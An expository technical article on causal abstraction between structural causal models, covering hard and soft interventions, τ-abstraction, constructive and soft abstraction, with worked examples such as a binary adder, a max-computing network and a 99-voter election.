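# Causal abstraction with interventions that change mechanisms

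## Causal models, interventions and what it means for one model to abstract another

Causal abstraction is a relation between two causal models of the same system, one detailed and one coarse. The coarse model abstracts the detailed one if it correctly predicts, at its own level of description, the effects of interventions on the system. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) lists weather patterns, human brains, batteries, epidemics and deep learning models among the systems researchers have studied in this way.

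A litre of gas holds roughly 10²² particles. Nobody can measure them all, so an engineer who wants to know what heating the gas will do reasons about temperature and pressure instead. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) examines when such reasoning is safe. For gases, statistical physics justifies it, but in many other fields people work with aggregate measurements and have little theory to tell them whether the aggregates behave like causes. For example, researchers once thought that total blood cholesterol caused heart disease, but they got contradictory results when they assigned patients to diets that raised or lowered it. The total is the sum of LDL and HDL cholesterol, which have opposite effects on heart disease. Raising it therefore has no single effect, because two diets can raise the total equally while one raises mostly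 LDL and the other mostly HDL.

### A causal model with two variables

A structural causal model has exogenous variables, which represent outside influences and whose values are taken as given, and endogenous variables, which the model explains. Each endogenous variable has a mechanism, which is a function that computes its value from its direct causes, called its parents. A context assigns a value to every exogenous variable. A solution assigns values to the endogenous variables so that every mechanism is satisfied at once. If no variable is a direct or indirect cause of itself, the model is acyclic and each context has exactly one solution, which can be found by working from causes to effects. A probabilistic model adds a distribution over contexts, which the mechanisms turn into a distribution over solutions.

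Geiger and colleagues use a small example. X is a digit from 0 to 9, and Y is True or False according to the mechanism Y = [X > 5], where the brackets stand for the truth value of what is inside them. X gets its value from outside the model, so one could write X = U with an exogenous U. Geiger and colleagues, who work with deterministic models, leave U out and give X a default value of 0, which any input overwrites. Y is therefore False by default and True when the input is 7.

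An intervention changes one or more mechanisms and leaves the others unchanged. A hard intervention replaces a mechanism with a constant. Fixing Y to True, for instance, removes the arrow from X to Y because X no longer affects Y. A soft intervention replaces the mechanism with another function that may still depend on the variable's parents, such as Y = [X ≤ 5]. An interventional takes the existing mechanism as input and returns an edited version, such as one that negates the output of Y's mechanism.

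| Operation on Y | Resulting mechanism | Y at X = 0 | Y at X = 7 | Applied twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | X > 5 | False | True | no change |
| Hard: fix to True | True | True | True | same as once |
| Soft: replace by X ≤ 5 | X ≤ 5 | True | False | same as once |
| Interventional: negate | not (X > 5) | True | False | original model returns |

The soft intervention and the interventional have the same result on the original model, but their results can differ on a model that has already been changed. If an earlier intervention fixed Y to True, the soft intervention still produces [X ≤ 5], while the interventional negates the constant True and produces the constant False.

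Hard interventions are soft interventions whose new function is constant, and soft interventions are interventionals that ignore the old mechanism. An interventional can edit several mechanisms together, and the edited model may have no solution. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, an interventional negates Y's mechanism and sets X to 6 when Y is True and 0 when Y is False. This creates a cycle in which X = 6 forces Y to be False, which forces X = 0, which forces Y to be True, which forces X = 6 again, so no pair of values satisfies both mechanisms.

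Definitions of a soft intervention also differ in how much they permit. *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (Massidda, Geiger and colleagues, 2022) allows the new function to depend only on parents that the variable already had. Geiger and colleagues allow it to depend on any variable in the model, so a result that holds under the narrower definition may not hold under the wider one.

### Other names for the same operations

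Terminology varies in this literature. Rubenstein and colleagues call hard interventions "perfect", and other authors call them "structural", "surgical" or "atomic". Geiger and colleagues, however, use "atomic" for any intervention that targets a single variable, whether or not it is hard.

The term "structural" comes from Eberhardt and Scheines, in *Interventions and Causal Inference* (2007), and is a little broader than "hard". A structural intervention cuts all the arrows into its target and then sets the target's distribution, which need not be concentrated on a single value. Their standard example is a coin flip that assigns patients to a drug or a placebo. They contrast this with a "parametric" intervention, which keeps the arrows and changes only how the target depends on its causes. A parametric intervention is close to a soft intervention. In their main example, an experimenter adds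 $10,000 a year to each subject's existing income, and income still depends on education and parental income. This goes further than a soft intervention because it edits the existing mechanism, which makes it an interventional.

Later authors have resolved that ambiguity in different ways. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026) defines parametric interventions as exactly the operations that Geiger and colleagues call interventionals. Readers who see the term "parametric" should check whether the new mechanism refers to the old one.

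### Two maps and a consistency condition

Two functions connect a low-level model L to a high-level model H. The state map τ turns each full assignment of values in L into a full assignment of values in H, as when the motions of all the particles in a gas determine its temperature and pressure. The intervention map ω turns interventions on L into interventions on H. It usually covers only allowed interventions, which are those the modeller can perform or has some reason to care about.

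The two models are consistent if, for every allowed intervention i on L,

τ(Solve(L under i)) = Solve(H under ω(i)).

Two routes lead from a low-level intervention to a high-level outcome. One can intervene on L, solve it and summarise the solution with τ, or translate the intervention with ω, apply it to H and solve H. The equation requires both routes to give the same outcome, in which case mathematicians say that the diagram commutes.

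A small case of a theorem by Rubenstein and colleagues illustrates the condition. Suppose L has two causes, W₁ and W₂, and two effects, Z₁ = W₁ + 3W₂ and Z₂ = 2W₁, and τ averages the causes and, separately, the effects. Setting (W₁, W₂) to (1, 5) in L gives effects of 16 and 2, which average 9. Applying τ first gives an average cause of 3, and H also gives 9 if it has the mechanism "average effect = 3 × average cause". Setting the causes to (5, 1) leaves their average at 3 but changes the effects to 8 and 10, which also average 9.

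This works because one unit of W₁ adds 1 + 2 = 3 to the sum of the effects and one unit of W₂ adds 3 + 0 = 3, so it does not matter which cause increases. In general, with n causes and m effects, each column of the coefficient matrix must sum to the same number a, and the high-level slope is then an/m. (The theorem as printed in Rubenstein and colleagues has a/m, which lacks the factor n.) It also matters that the allowed interventions set all the causes together, all the effects together, or both. An intervention on W₁ alone would leave the average cause dependent on W₂, so "set the average to 3" would not describe it.

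### From exact transformations to τ-abstractions

Rubenstein and colleagues defined exact transformations for probabilistic models. H is an exact transformation of L under τ if there is an intervention map ω such that, for every allowed intervention i on L, passing L's distribution under i through τ yields H's distribution under ω(i). The map ω must be surjective, meaning that every allowed intervention on H has at least one low-level intervention that implements it. It must also preserve order, so if an intervention j does everything that i does and possibly more, ω(j) must do everything that ω(i) does.

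The need for the order condition is less obvious, and they illustrate it with a low-level model in which X₁ is always 1, X₂ is random, and the high-level variable is their sum. Fixing X₂ to 0 makes the sum 1, and fixing X₁ to 0 as well makes it 0. The second step only adds to the first intervention at the low level, but at the high level "set the sum to 0" contradicts "set the sum to 1", which is already in force. Every distribution matches in this example, and only the order condition excludes it.

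In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) argued that one model can be an exact transformation of another even when no one would regard the two as a coarse and a fine description of the same thing. If any two unrelated models allow only the empty intervention, and each gives probability one to a single context, then each is an exact transformation of the other, because τ can map every state to the one state that the other model reaches. They rule this out by requiring the match to hold for every distribution over the low-level contexts, a condition they call uniform transformation.

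That is not enough, because ω remains free. Consider two models with binary variables X₁ and X₂. In one, X₁ causes X₂ through the mechanism X₂ = X₁. In the other, the variables are independent. Let the allowed interventions be "set X₁" in the causal model and "set both variables to the same value" in the independent one. If τ is the identity and ω translates "set X₁ to 1" as "set both to 1", the models match in both directions, because ω supplies the causal effect that the independent model lacks.

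The remedy is to derive ω from τ, and for this Beckers and Halpern use restriction sets. The restriction set of a hard intervention is the set of all full states that agree with it. For "set X₁ to 1" in the example it is {(1, 0), (1, 1)}. The rule is as follows:

ω(i) = j exactly when τ carries the restriction set of i onto the restriction set of j.

At most one j can meet this condition for a given i. If none does, ω is undefined at i. When τ is the identity, ω can now map "set X₁ to 1" only to "set X₁ to 1", and the two models differ on X₂, as expected.

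Beckers and Halpern illustrate the rule with an example in which 99 people vote on a proposition after a campaign with two advertisements. The high-level model keeps the advertisements, the number of votes in favour in each of three groups of 33, and the winner. An intervention that fixes all 33 votes in one group, 20 of them in favour, has a restriction set that maps onto the high-level states in which that group's total is 20. This is the restriction set of a high-level intervention, so ω has a value. An intervention that sets only the third voter's vote, to "in favour", has a restriction set that maps onto the high-level states in which the total for that voter's group is at least 1. No high-level hard intervention has that restriction set, so ω has no value for this intervention.

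Given ω, the high-level model is a τ-abstraction of the low-level model if three conditions hold. First, τ must reach every high-level state. Second, some map from the low-level contexts onto the high-level contexts must make the consistency equation hold in every low-level context and for every allowed low-level intervention. Third, the allowed high-level interventions must be exactly those that ω produces.

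Every τ-abstraction gives rise to exact transformations, but the converse fails. In an exact transformation, the modeller may choose ω and the probabilities to make the models fit, whereas in a τ-abstraction ω follows from τ and the equation must hold in every context, so a mismatch cannot be masked by the choice of probabilities. τ must also reach every high-level state, which rules out high-level models with extra states that have no low-level counterpart. Restriction sets of this kind describe only interventions that set variables to constants. Massidda and colleagues later extended them to soft interventions and used the extension to develop a stricter definition, soft abstraction.

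### Alignments and constructive abstraction

A τ-abstraction maps whole low-level states to whole high-level states and need not identify which part of the low-level model a given high-level variable summarises. In *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models*, a review of the competing definitions, Zennaro (2022) points out that under Rubenstein and colleagues' definition one low-level variable may contribute to several high-level ones.

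Beckers and Halpern give an example in which two high-level variables depend on some of the same low-level variables. In a grid of 100 by 100 black or white pixels, one high-level variable counts the black pixels in the upper half and another counts those in the left half, so both counts include the upper-left quarter. The high-level model is a τ-abstraction if one intervenes on both counts together, but no setting of pixels fixes one count and leaves the other free to take all its values. It is therefore not what Beckers and Halpern call a strong τ-abstraction, which requires every high-level intervention to have a low-level counterpart.

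An alignment, as Geiger and colleagues define it, assigns to each high-level variable a non-empty group of low-level variables and a map from the group's joint values to the values of the high-level variable. The groups do not overlap, and any low-level variables outside them form a remainder that the high-level model ignores. The alignment determines τ, which applies each group's map to that group's values. It also determines ω for hard interventions that set whole groups, since one can translate them group by group. H is a constructive abstraction of L if it is an exact transformation of L under τ and ω.

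A climate model in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) comes close to this pattern. Its low-level variables are wind speeds and sea surface temperatures on a grid over the equatorial Pacific. All the wind speeds form one group, which determines a single high-level cause, and all the temperatures form another, which determines a single high-level effect. One value of that effect corresponds to El Niño. Many wind patterns map to the same value of the high-level cause, and the model is useful only to the extent that those patterns have the same high-level effect.

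Beckers and Halpern introduced the term "constructive abstraction" and defined it in terms of strong τ-abstraction. They conjectured that every strong τ-abstraction is constructive, given minor technical conditions that they did not specify. John Wentworth, in *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, doubted this and proposed a counterexample in which the low-level model shuffles its variables by a permutation that is itself a variable. Every unshuffled high-level variable then depends on the permutation, so the groups of low-level variables that determine them must overlap, which constructive abstraction does not allow. Wentworth could not rule out that a different state map would make the abstraction constructive. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) also presents strong τ-abstractions that are not constructive. The conjecture is therefore false in general, but a restricted version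 could still hold under the unspecified conditions.

Geiger and colleagues show that any alignment consists of three operations in a fixed order. Marginalisation drops the variables in the remainder and connects their parents directly to their children. Variable merge turns each group of variables into one variable, whose values are the joint values of the group. Value merge then treats some of those values as the same. A philosophical example of this last step is a bird trained to peck at anything red. If it pecks at a crimson target, citing crimson as the cause is misleading, because the bird would have pecked at scarlet too. A variable with the values "red" and "not red" describes the cause better.

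### A network that computes a maximum

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the operations with a small neural network that returns the larger of two positive numbers. Its three intermediate units use the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0:

- Y₁ = ReLU(X₁ − X₂)
- Y₂ = ReLU(X₂ − X₁)
- Y₃ = ReLU(X₁ + X₂)

The output is Z = ½(Y₁ + Y₂ + Y₃). For inputs 3 and 5, the units have values 0, 2 and 8, and the output is 5. The network works because Y₁ + Y₂ is the distance between the inputs, and half of the inputs' sum plus half of their distance is their maximum.

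| Step | Intermediate variables | Mechanism of Z |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | Y₁, Y₂, Y₃ | ½(Y₁ + Y₂ + Y₃) |
| Drop Y₃ | Y₁, Y₂ | ½(Y₁ + Y₂ + X₁ + X₂) |
| Merge Y₁ and Y₂ | Y* = (Y₁, Y₂) | the same, with the two components of Y* |
| Merge the values of Y* | Y* = 1 or 0 | X₁ if Y* = 1, X₂ if Y* = 0 |

The final model resembles a procedure that a person might write. It checks whether the first number is at least as large as the second, then returns the correct one. The value merge needs a correction. Geiger and colleagues set Y* to 1 when Y₁ ≥ 0, but Y₁ is a ReLU output, so this condition always holds. The condition should be Y₂ = 0, which holds exactly when X₁ ≥ X₂.

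With that correction, the last model agrees with the network under every intervention on the inputs, but not under interventions on Y*. Suppose the inputs are 3 and 5, and we fix (Y₁, Y₂) to (2, 0), the values that the inputs 5 and 3 would have produced. The network's output is ½(2 + 0 + 8) = 5. The alignment translates this intervention as setting Y* to 1, which makes the high-level output X₁, or 3. Other constants do not help. If we fix Y₁ to a and Y₂ to 0, the output is ½(a + X₁ + X₂), and no choice of a makes this equal to X₁ for all inputs. A soft intervention works if it replaces Y₁'s mechanism with X₁ − X₂, without the ReLU, and Y₂'s with 0. The output is then ½(X₁ − X₂ + X₁ + X₂), which equals X₁ for all inputs.

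## Finding out why a fixed-value intervention does not carry over

In the network that computes a maximum, fixing the intermediate units to constants did not have the effect the high-level model predicted. Failures like this have several causes, and each needs a different repair. A binary adder from Massidda and colleagues isolates one cause and is small enough to check by hand.

### A binary adder with one bit fixed

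The low-level model is a circuit that adds two input bits, X₁ and X₂. It produces a carry bit, X₃ = X₁ AND X₂, and a sum bit, X₄ = X₁ XOR X₂, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. The high-level model adds two numbers, Y₃ = Y₁ + Y₂, where Y₁ and Y₂ can be 0 or 1 and Y₃ can be 0, 1, 2 or 3. The alignment pairs X₁ with Y₁, X₂ with Y₂, and the group {X₃, X₄} with Y₃. The state map for that group converts the two bits from binary to a number, τ(x₃, x₄) = 2x₃ + x₄.

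Without intervention, the two models agree on every input. If we fix X₄ to 1, as a faulty wire might, X₃ still responds to the inputs.

| Inputs X₁, X₂ | X₃, X₄ normally | Y₃ normally | X₃, X₄ after fixing X₄ to 1 | Y₃ after fixing X₄ to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 2 | 1, 1 | 3 |

Y₃ goes from 0, 1, 1, 2 to 1, 1, 1, 3. A hard intervention on Y₃ would give the same value in every row, so none can reproduce 1, 1, 1, 3. Setting Y₃ to 1 comes closest, matching three of the four rows.

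Comparing restriction sets leads to the same conclusion. The restriction set of "set X₄ to 1" contains the eight circuit states in which X₄ is 1. τ maps these onto the high-level states in which Y₁ and Y₂ can take any value and Y₃ is 1 or 3. A hard intervention either fixes Y₃ to one value or allows all four. None allows exactly {1, 3}, so ω is undefined.

The adder does not fail because τ discards information. The circuit has 16 possible states, the high-level model also has 16, and τ pairs them one to one. The difficulty is that Y₃ is a single variable, so a hard intervention fixes both of its bits or neither. The other ways of fixing one bit run into the same problem:

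| Intervention on the circuit | Y₃ for inputs 00, 01, 10, 11 | Values of Y₃ that the restriction set permits | Best hard match on Y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix X₄ to 1 | 1, 1, 1, 3 | 1, 3 | set to 1 (3 of 4 inputs) |
| Fix X₄ to 0 | 0, 0, 0, 2 | 0, 2 | set to 0 (3 of 4) |
| Fix X₃ to 1 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 2, 3 | set to 2 or to 3 (2 of 4) |
| Fix X₃ to 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1 | do nothing (3 of 4) |
| Fix X₃ and X₄ to 1 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | set to 3 (4 of 4) |

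Setting X₄ to 1 corresponds to a soft intervention at the high level, which changes the rule for Y₃ to 2Y₁Y₂ + 1.

Rubenstein and colleagues offer a quick test for when the state space is too large to list. If no high-level variable is constant after a low-level intervention, then no non-empty hard intervention on the high-level model can produce the result. One can check for constant variables by simulation, provided the inputs cover enough cases. If no run had both inputs equal to 1, Y₃ would equal 1 in every run with X₄ fixed to 1, and the intervention would be mistaken for "set Y₃ to 1".

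### Three causes and their signs

When a hard intervention does not carry over, the table below gives three things to look for.

| Cause | Sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The intervention fixes only part of a group | The fixed variables include some members of a group and omit others | Fix the whole group, or use a soft intervention at the high level |
| Low-level settings with different effects produce the same high-level value | The effects change while the high-level value stays the same | Split the high-level variable, or average over the settings |
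| The quantity of interest is spread over several variables that also carry other quantities | Fixing the quantity disturbs another high-level variable | Edit the mechanisms so that only this quantity changes |

The adder is a case of partial fixing, which can be detected by comparing the list of fixed variables with the alignment. This is safer than checking only whether ω is undefined, because partial fixing can also give ω a wrong value. In a reduced version of an example from Beckers and Halpern, a high-level variable Y is 1 when X₁ or X₃ is 1. Fixing X₃ to 0 leaves both values of Y possible, since X₁ can be 0 or 1, so the rule translates the intervention as "do nothing". But if X₁ was 0 and X₃ was 1, fixing X₃ to 0 changes Y from 1 to 0.

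A group can also extend over time. Rubenstein and colleagues summarise each process that converges by its limit. For example, a variable that follows the rule Xₜ₊₁ = ½Xₜ + 1 approaches 2. The high-level variable is this limit, and its group contains X at every time step. Holding X at 0 throughout makes the limit 0. Holding X at 0 only at even time steps makes it alternate between 0 and 1, so it has no limit and τ is undefined.

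An intervention can fix every variable in a group and still fail to carry over. Each cholesterol diet fixes both LDL and HDL, so ω has a value, but their total does not determine the effect. Beckers and Halpern warn against replacing variables with their sum in such cases. The intervention in the maximum network failed in the same way. For inputs 3 and 5, fixing (Y₁, Y₂) to (2, 0) gives an output of 5 and fixing them to (4, 0) gives 6, although both settings map to Y* = 1.

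It helps to tell these causes apart by distinguishing between merging variables and merging values, as Xia and Bareinboim (2025) also do in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*. Partial fixing is a mismatch between an intervention and the way variables are merged. Ambiguity comes from merging values, and no high-level intervention will remove it, because the high-level value does not contain the information that matters.

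For cholesterol, one can remove the ambiguity by returning to LDL and HDL as separate variables. *From Local to Cluster* (2026) avoids it by treating a cluster of variables as a vector of all its members' values rather than a total. Intervening on the cluster then means setting every member, but the values are no simpler than before. *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions* (2024) keeps the coarse variable and defines the effect of setting it as a weighted average of the effects of the low-level settings that could produce the chosen value.

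Quantities spread across several variables require a different approach. Beckers and Halpern describe an object with mass M, velocity V and height H, and a high-level model with kinetic energy K = ½MV² and potential energy P = 9.81MH. If M, V and H are all 1, then K is 0.5 and P is 9.81. Because both energies depend on mass, fixing M at 2 raises K to 1 but also raises P to 19.62, whereas an intervention on K alone should leave P unchanged.

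Fixing V to a constant does not work in general, because the constant that gives K a desired value k depends on the mass. Replacing V's mechanism with √(2k/M) makes K equal k for every positive mass and leaves P unchanged. The same difficulty arises in neural networks, where one quantity may be spread over many units that also carry other quantities. Geiger and colleagues address this by extending exact transformations from hard interventions to interventionals, which can edit one quantity and keep the rest of what the mechanisms compute.

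### Keeping hard interventions and allowing fewer of them

The most conservative remedy for partial fixing is to keep the state map, both models and hard interventions, but allow fewer of those interventions. In the adder, one may then fix both X₃ and X₄ or neither.

Each of the four bits in the circuit can be free, fixed to 0 or fixed to 1, which gives 3⁴ = 81 hard interventions, including the empty one. Requiring X₃ and X₄ to be both free or both fixed leaves 45 of these. The high-level model also has 3 × 3 × 5 = 45 hard interventions. ω matches the two sets one to one, and each pair satisfies the consistency equation. The restriction therefore removes 36 interventions from the circuit and none from the high-level model.

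Rubenstein and colleagues argue that any causal model needs a set of allowed interventions, because an intervention in a model should correspond to something that someone could do, at least hypothetically. On this view, there is a reason to restrict interventions beyond excluding a theory's counterexamples. Their example is a room with two light bulbs and a window. The room is light if either bulb is on or if light comes in from outside. Someone who cannot reach the switch and has no curtains can still remove the bulbs. The allowed interventions are then to remove the first bulb, the second, both or neither. They do not include turning a bulb on or setting the light in the room directly.

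Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, add that some formal interventions do not intuitively correspond to any explicit action. A modeller has little reason to reject an abstraction for failing on such an intervention.

The choice of allowed interventions also affects how small the high-level model can be. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that if no allowed intervention fixes the value of certain variables in an acyclic model, those variables can be removed, and the smaller model is an exact transformation of the original. If the removed variables were common causes of others, the smaller model's exogenous variables may be correlated. The theorem does not apply if the allowed interventions include one on a removed variable. Rubenstein and colleagues note that allowing a larger set of interventions would make every transformation in their main examples inexact.

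Restricting interventions to whole groups does not remove the ambiguity, because both cholesterol diets set both LDL and HDL. If every allowed diet also kept LDL and HDL in the same ratio, each total would correspond to only one pair of levels, and so to one effect on heart disease. The resulting model would be valid only for those diets.

### The election with 99 voters

Beckers and Halpern's election example shows how a modeller can start with a narrow set of allowed interventions and widen it safely. Each vote depends on the advertisements and on an exogenous variable for that voter. The low-level model also contains the total number of votes in favour, while the high-level model represents the result only by the winner.

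Beckers and Halpern at first allow interventions only on the advertisements, which appear unchanged in both models, so ω is the identity. They say that excluding interventions on individual votes is critical here. Suppose that 20 people in the first group would vote in favour, and an intervention makes the third voter vote in favour. If that voter was already in favour, the group's subtotal stays at 20. Otherwise it becomes 21. Which of these happens cannot be determined from the subtotal alone, so no fixed value for the subtotal is correct in both cases.

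Deriving ω from τ shows which other interventions carry over. We can set all the votes in a group, the overall total, or any combination of these along with the advertisements. For example, suppose we set the first group's votes so that 20 are in favour, and the advertisements produce 15 and 16 votes in favour in the other two groups. The total is 51, which meets the threshold of 50, so the proposition passes. The high-level model gives the same result when we set the first subtotal to 20.

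There are 573,166,440 ways to choose which 20 of the group's 33 members vote in favour. Each is a micro-realisation of "set the first subtotal to 20", meaning a low-level intervention that brings it about. They all have the same effect on the outcome because the total counts every vote equally. If the voters were shareholders with different numbers of shares, a subtotal of 20 people could correspond to many different numbers of shares, and the example would fail through ambiguity even though each intervention sets the votes of a whole group.

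Beckers and Halpern group voters who respond to the advertisements in the same way, and *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* describes the groups similarly. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, show that voters in a group need not respond alike. They let each voter respond differently to the advertisements, keep all the individual exogenous variables as inputs to the group's mechanism, and still obtain a constructive abstraction. For interventions on whole groups, it matters more that the votes have equal effects than similar causes.

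### Strong abstraction

A modeller who chooses the allowed interventions by hand could choose so few that the high-level model is hardly tested. Strong τ-abstraction removes this freedom. It makes two demands:

- The allowed high-level interventions must include every hard intervention on the high-level model, and each must have a low-level counterpart.
- The consistency equation must hold for every low-level intervention at which ω is defined, in every context.

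Both sets of interventions then follow from τ. The adder meets both demands with its 45 pairs, even though ω is undefined for the other 36 interventions on the circuit. The election also meets them once we allow interventions on whole groups and on the total. Strong abstraction is thus the best outcome the conservative remedy can achieve. Someone who uses only the high-level model can perform any hard intervention on it and know that the prediction corresponds to something in the detailed model.

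Some useful abstractions are not strong. The model with two overlapping pixel counts fails the first requirement, and the energy example fails the second. If we fix the mass to any positive number, every combination of kinetic and potential energy remains possible for some velocity and height, so ω maps the intervention to the empty intervention. But changing the mass changes both energies whenever they are not zero. Beckers and Halpern recover a τ-abstraction by allowing only the empty intervention and interventions that set mass, velocity and height together, which correspond to setting both energies.

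In another of Beckers and Halpern's examples, the low-level variables X₁, X₂ and X₃ are binary and independent, and the high-level variables are "X₁ or X₃" and "X₂ or X₃". As in the reduced example above, ω translates "set X₃ to 0" as "do nothing", which can be wrong. Beckers and Halpern restore consistency by allowing only interventions that include setting X₃ to 0. The high-level variables then equal X₁ and X₂, and every high-level intervention has a counterpart. But this restriction excludes the empty intervention, so the high-level model does not describe the system without intervention. Lorenz and Tull rule out such cases in their definition of strong abstraction by requiring that both models allow the empty intervention and that ω match one with the other.

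### What the restriction costs

If an intervention is excluded, the high-level model can't be used to predict its effects. An engineer who wants to know how a stuck sum bit affects addition in the adder has to go back to the circuit. The same limit applies to intermediate steps. If the engineer fixes X₄ and then X₃, the high-level model covers the circuit before the first change and after the second, but not in between.

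In larger models, the excluded interventions can far outnumber those that carry over. Each of the 33 votes in one group of the election can be left free or fixed to either of two values, which gives 3³³, or about 5.6 × 10¹⁵, possible interventions. Only the empty intervention and the 2³³ interventions that set every vote carry over, which is about one in 650,000. But this count is a poor measure of the practical loss, because a campaign can choose its advertisements but cannot set the votes of 17 chosen people.

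Excluding interventions is acceptable when nobody can perform them or nobody needs to know their effects. A commenter on *Definitions of Causal Abstraction* gives the example of freezing half a room and burning the other half so that the average kinetic energy stays the same. Temperature would then be a poor guide to what happens next, but it is still useful for predicting what a heater will do.

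Epidemic models are a more practical example. In *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-based Simulators*, Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2023) study how to replace a slow simulation of many individuals with a faster, coarser model, called a surrogate. In their example, each person occupies a cell on a grid and is susceptible, infected or recovered. A susceptible person with k infected neighbours becomes infected at the next step with probability 1 − (1 − α)ᵏ, where α is the transmission rate. A lockdown sets α to 0 for a period, so nobody becomes infected during that time.

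Dyer and colleagues include only interventions that are feasible and relevant to a policymaker. Someone deciding when to impose a lockdown does not need a surrogate that can represent infecting one particular person. The surrogate must still predict the effects of lockdowns correctly, and matching the simulator without interventions does not guarantee that. In their experiments, surrogates trained only on runs without interventions could mispredict the effects of policies and rank worse policies above better ones, while those trained on runs with the relevant interventions closely matched the simulator.

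The same surrogate could be useless to a health authority that wants to isolate particular people. Isolating an infected person with four susceptible neighbours can prevent infections that isolating one with four recovered neighbours would not. A model that tracks only the number of infected people represents both actions identically. Restricting the set of allowed interventions does not help here, because it excludes the ones the authority wants to use.

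Hard interventions, which fix the values of variables, also cannot represent changes to how variables depend on their inputs. Massidda and colleagues give the example of increasing the weights in a neural network, after which the units still respond to their inputs but according to a different function.

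## Checking an abstraction when mechanisms are changed

An abstraction that covers changes to mechanisms, such as larger weights in a neural network, has to allow soft interventions. Beckers and Halpern derive ω from τ by comparing restriction sets, which works for hard interventions because no two of them have the same restriction set. Different soft interventions often share one, so their restriction sets are not enough to determine ω.

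Massidda and colleagues respond with two definitions. Low soft abstraction allows soft interventions on the low-level model and determines ω as long as the interventions on the high-level model are hard. Soft abstraction allows soft interventions on both models but requires the models to agree in more situations.

### Limits on the new mechanisms

Massidda and colleagues place two limits on soft interventions. The new mechanism must take the same kinds of input and produce values in the same range as the old one, so a true-or-false variable cannot become a number. The new mechanism may depend only on the variable's existing parents. If a doctor sets a drug dose by the patient's weight, an intervention could change the formula or give everyone the same dose, but it could not make the dose depend on age.

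An intervention can remove arrows but cannot add them, so an acyclic model stays acyclic and still has exactly one solution in every context. For the same reason, an intervention cannot make a variable depend on a new source of randomness. In a trial that assigns the dose by a coin flip, the coin must be an exogenous variable that the dose already depended on before the intervention.

Other authors allow a wider range of new mechanisms. Saulus and colleagues keep the endogenous parents but let the new mechanism use any exogenous variable. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* lets a high-level variable follow any fixed probability distribution, which may depend on any of the other high-level variables.

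A low-level intervention can satisfy the limit on parents even when its high-level counterpart violates it. Suppose that X₁, X₂ and X₃ are integers with X₃ = X₁ + 2X₂, and that the high-level variables Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃ indicate only whether each integer is even. Since 2X₂ is always even, the high-level mechanism is Y₃ = Y₁, and Y₂ is not a parent of Y₃. Changing the low-level mechanism to X₃ = X₁ + X₂ adds no parent at the low level. But X₃ is now even exactly when Y₁ and Y₂ are equal, so the high-level intervention would have to make Y₂ a parent of Y₃.

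### Soft restriction sets

Massidda and colleagues extend restriction sets to soft interventions by replacing the fixed values with the image of the new mechanism, which is the set of all values it can produce. If i gives the variables V new mechanisms f, then

SoftRst(i) = {x : the values of V in x belong to the image of f}.

Variables outside V can take any value. Massidda (2024), in *Frameworks for Representing and Learning Abstract Causal Models*, gives an example with five variables in which an intervention fixes X₃ to 2 and makes X₄ equal to 2X₂. The soft restriction set then contains the states in which X₃ is 2 and X₄ is even. (Massidda gives the variables real values, but the example requires X₂ to be an integer, since doubling a real number can produce any real number.)

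When an intervention changes several variables, the image contains the combinations of values that they can take together. For instance, if two variables copy the same parent, the soft restriction set contains only states in which they are equal. The image also covers every possible input to the new mechanism, including inputs that the model never produces.

A hard intervention replaces a mechanism with a constant function, whose image has one member, so its soft restriction set is the ordinary restriction set. For other interventions, the soft restriction set omits how outputs depend on inputs. For example, the mechanisms X₂ = 2E₂ and X₂ = −2E₂, where E₂ is an exogenous integer, have the same soft restriction set because both can produce exactly the even numbers.

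Massidda and colleagues also use these sets to order interventions. An intervention i precedes k if SoftRst(i) contains SoftRst(k), so k restricts the states at least as much as i does. Doing nothing precedes X₂ = 2E₂, which precedes X₂ = 4E₂, which precedes fixing X₂ to 8.

For hard interventions, this is Rubenstein and colleagues' order, in which k keeps all of i's changes whenever i precedes k. With soft interventions, k can replace i's changes. For example, the intervention X₂ = 2E₂ precedes fixing X₂ to 8, which replaces that mechanism. Two different interventions can also precede each other, as X₂ = 2E₂ and X₂ = −2E₂ do, so the relation is not a partial order, although Massidda and colleagues call it one.

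### Low soft abstraction

Low soft abstraction uses the same maps on states and contexts as τ-abstraction, and the letter τ stands for both below. H is a low soft abstraction of L if some ω assigns an allowed high-level intervention to every allowed low-level intervention, leaves no allowed high-level intervention without a counterpart, and meets two conditions for every allowed low-level intervention i:

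- τ carries SoftRst(i) onto SoftRst(ω(i)).
- In every context e, solving L under i and applying τ gives the same state as solving H under ω(i) in the context τ(e).

Massidda and colleagues illustrate the definition with a low-level model that multiplies two integers. Its mechanisms are X₁ = E₁, X₂ = E₂ and X₃ = X₁X₂. The high-level model has Y₁ = U₁, Y₂ = U₂ and Y₃ = Y₁ OR Y₂. The function τ maps each integer to True if it is even and False if it is odd. The models agree because a product is even exactly when at least one factor is even.

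Changing the mechanism of X₂ to X₂ = 2E₂ makes X₂ always even, but this is not a hard intervention, since X₂ still varies with E₂. The intervention's soft restriction set contains all states in which X₂ is even, and τ maps these onto the high-level states in which Y₂ is True. Among hard interventions, only "set Y₂ to True" has these high-level states as its restriction set.

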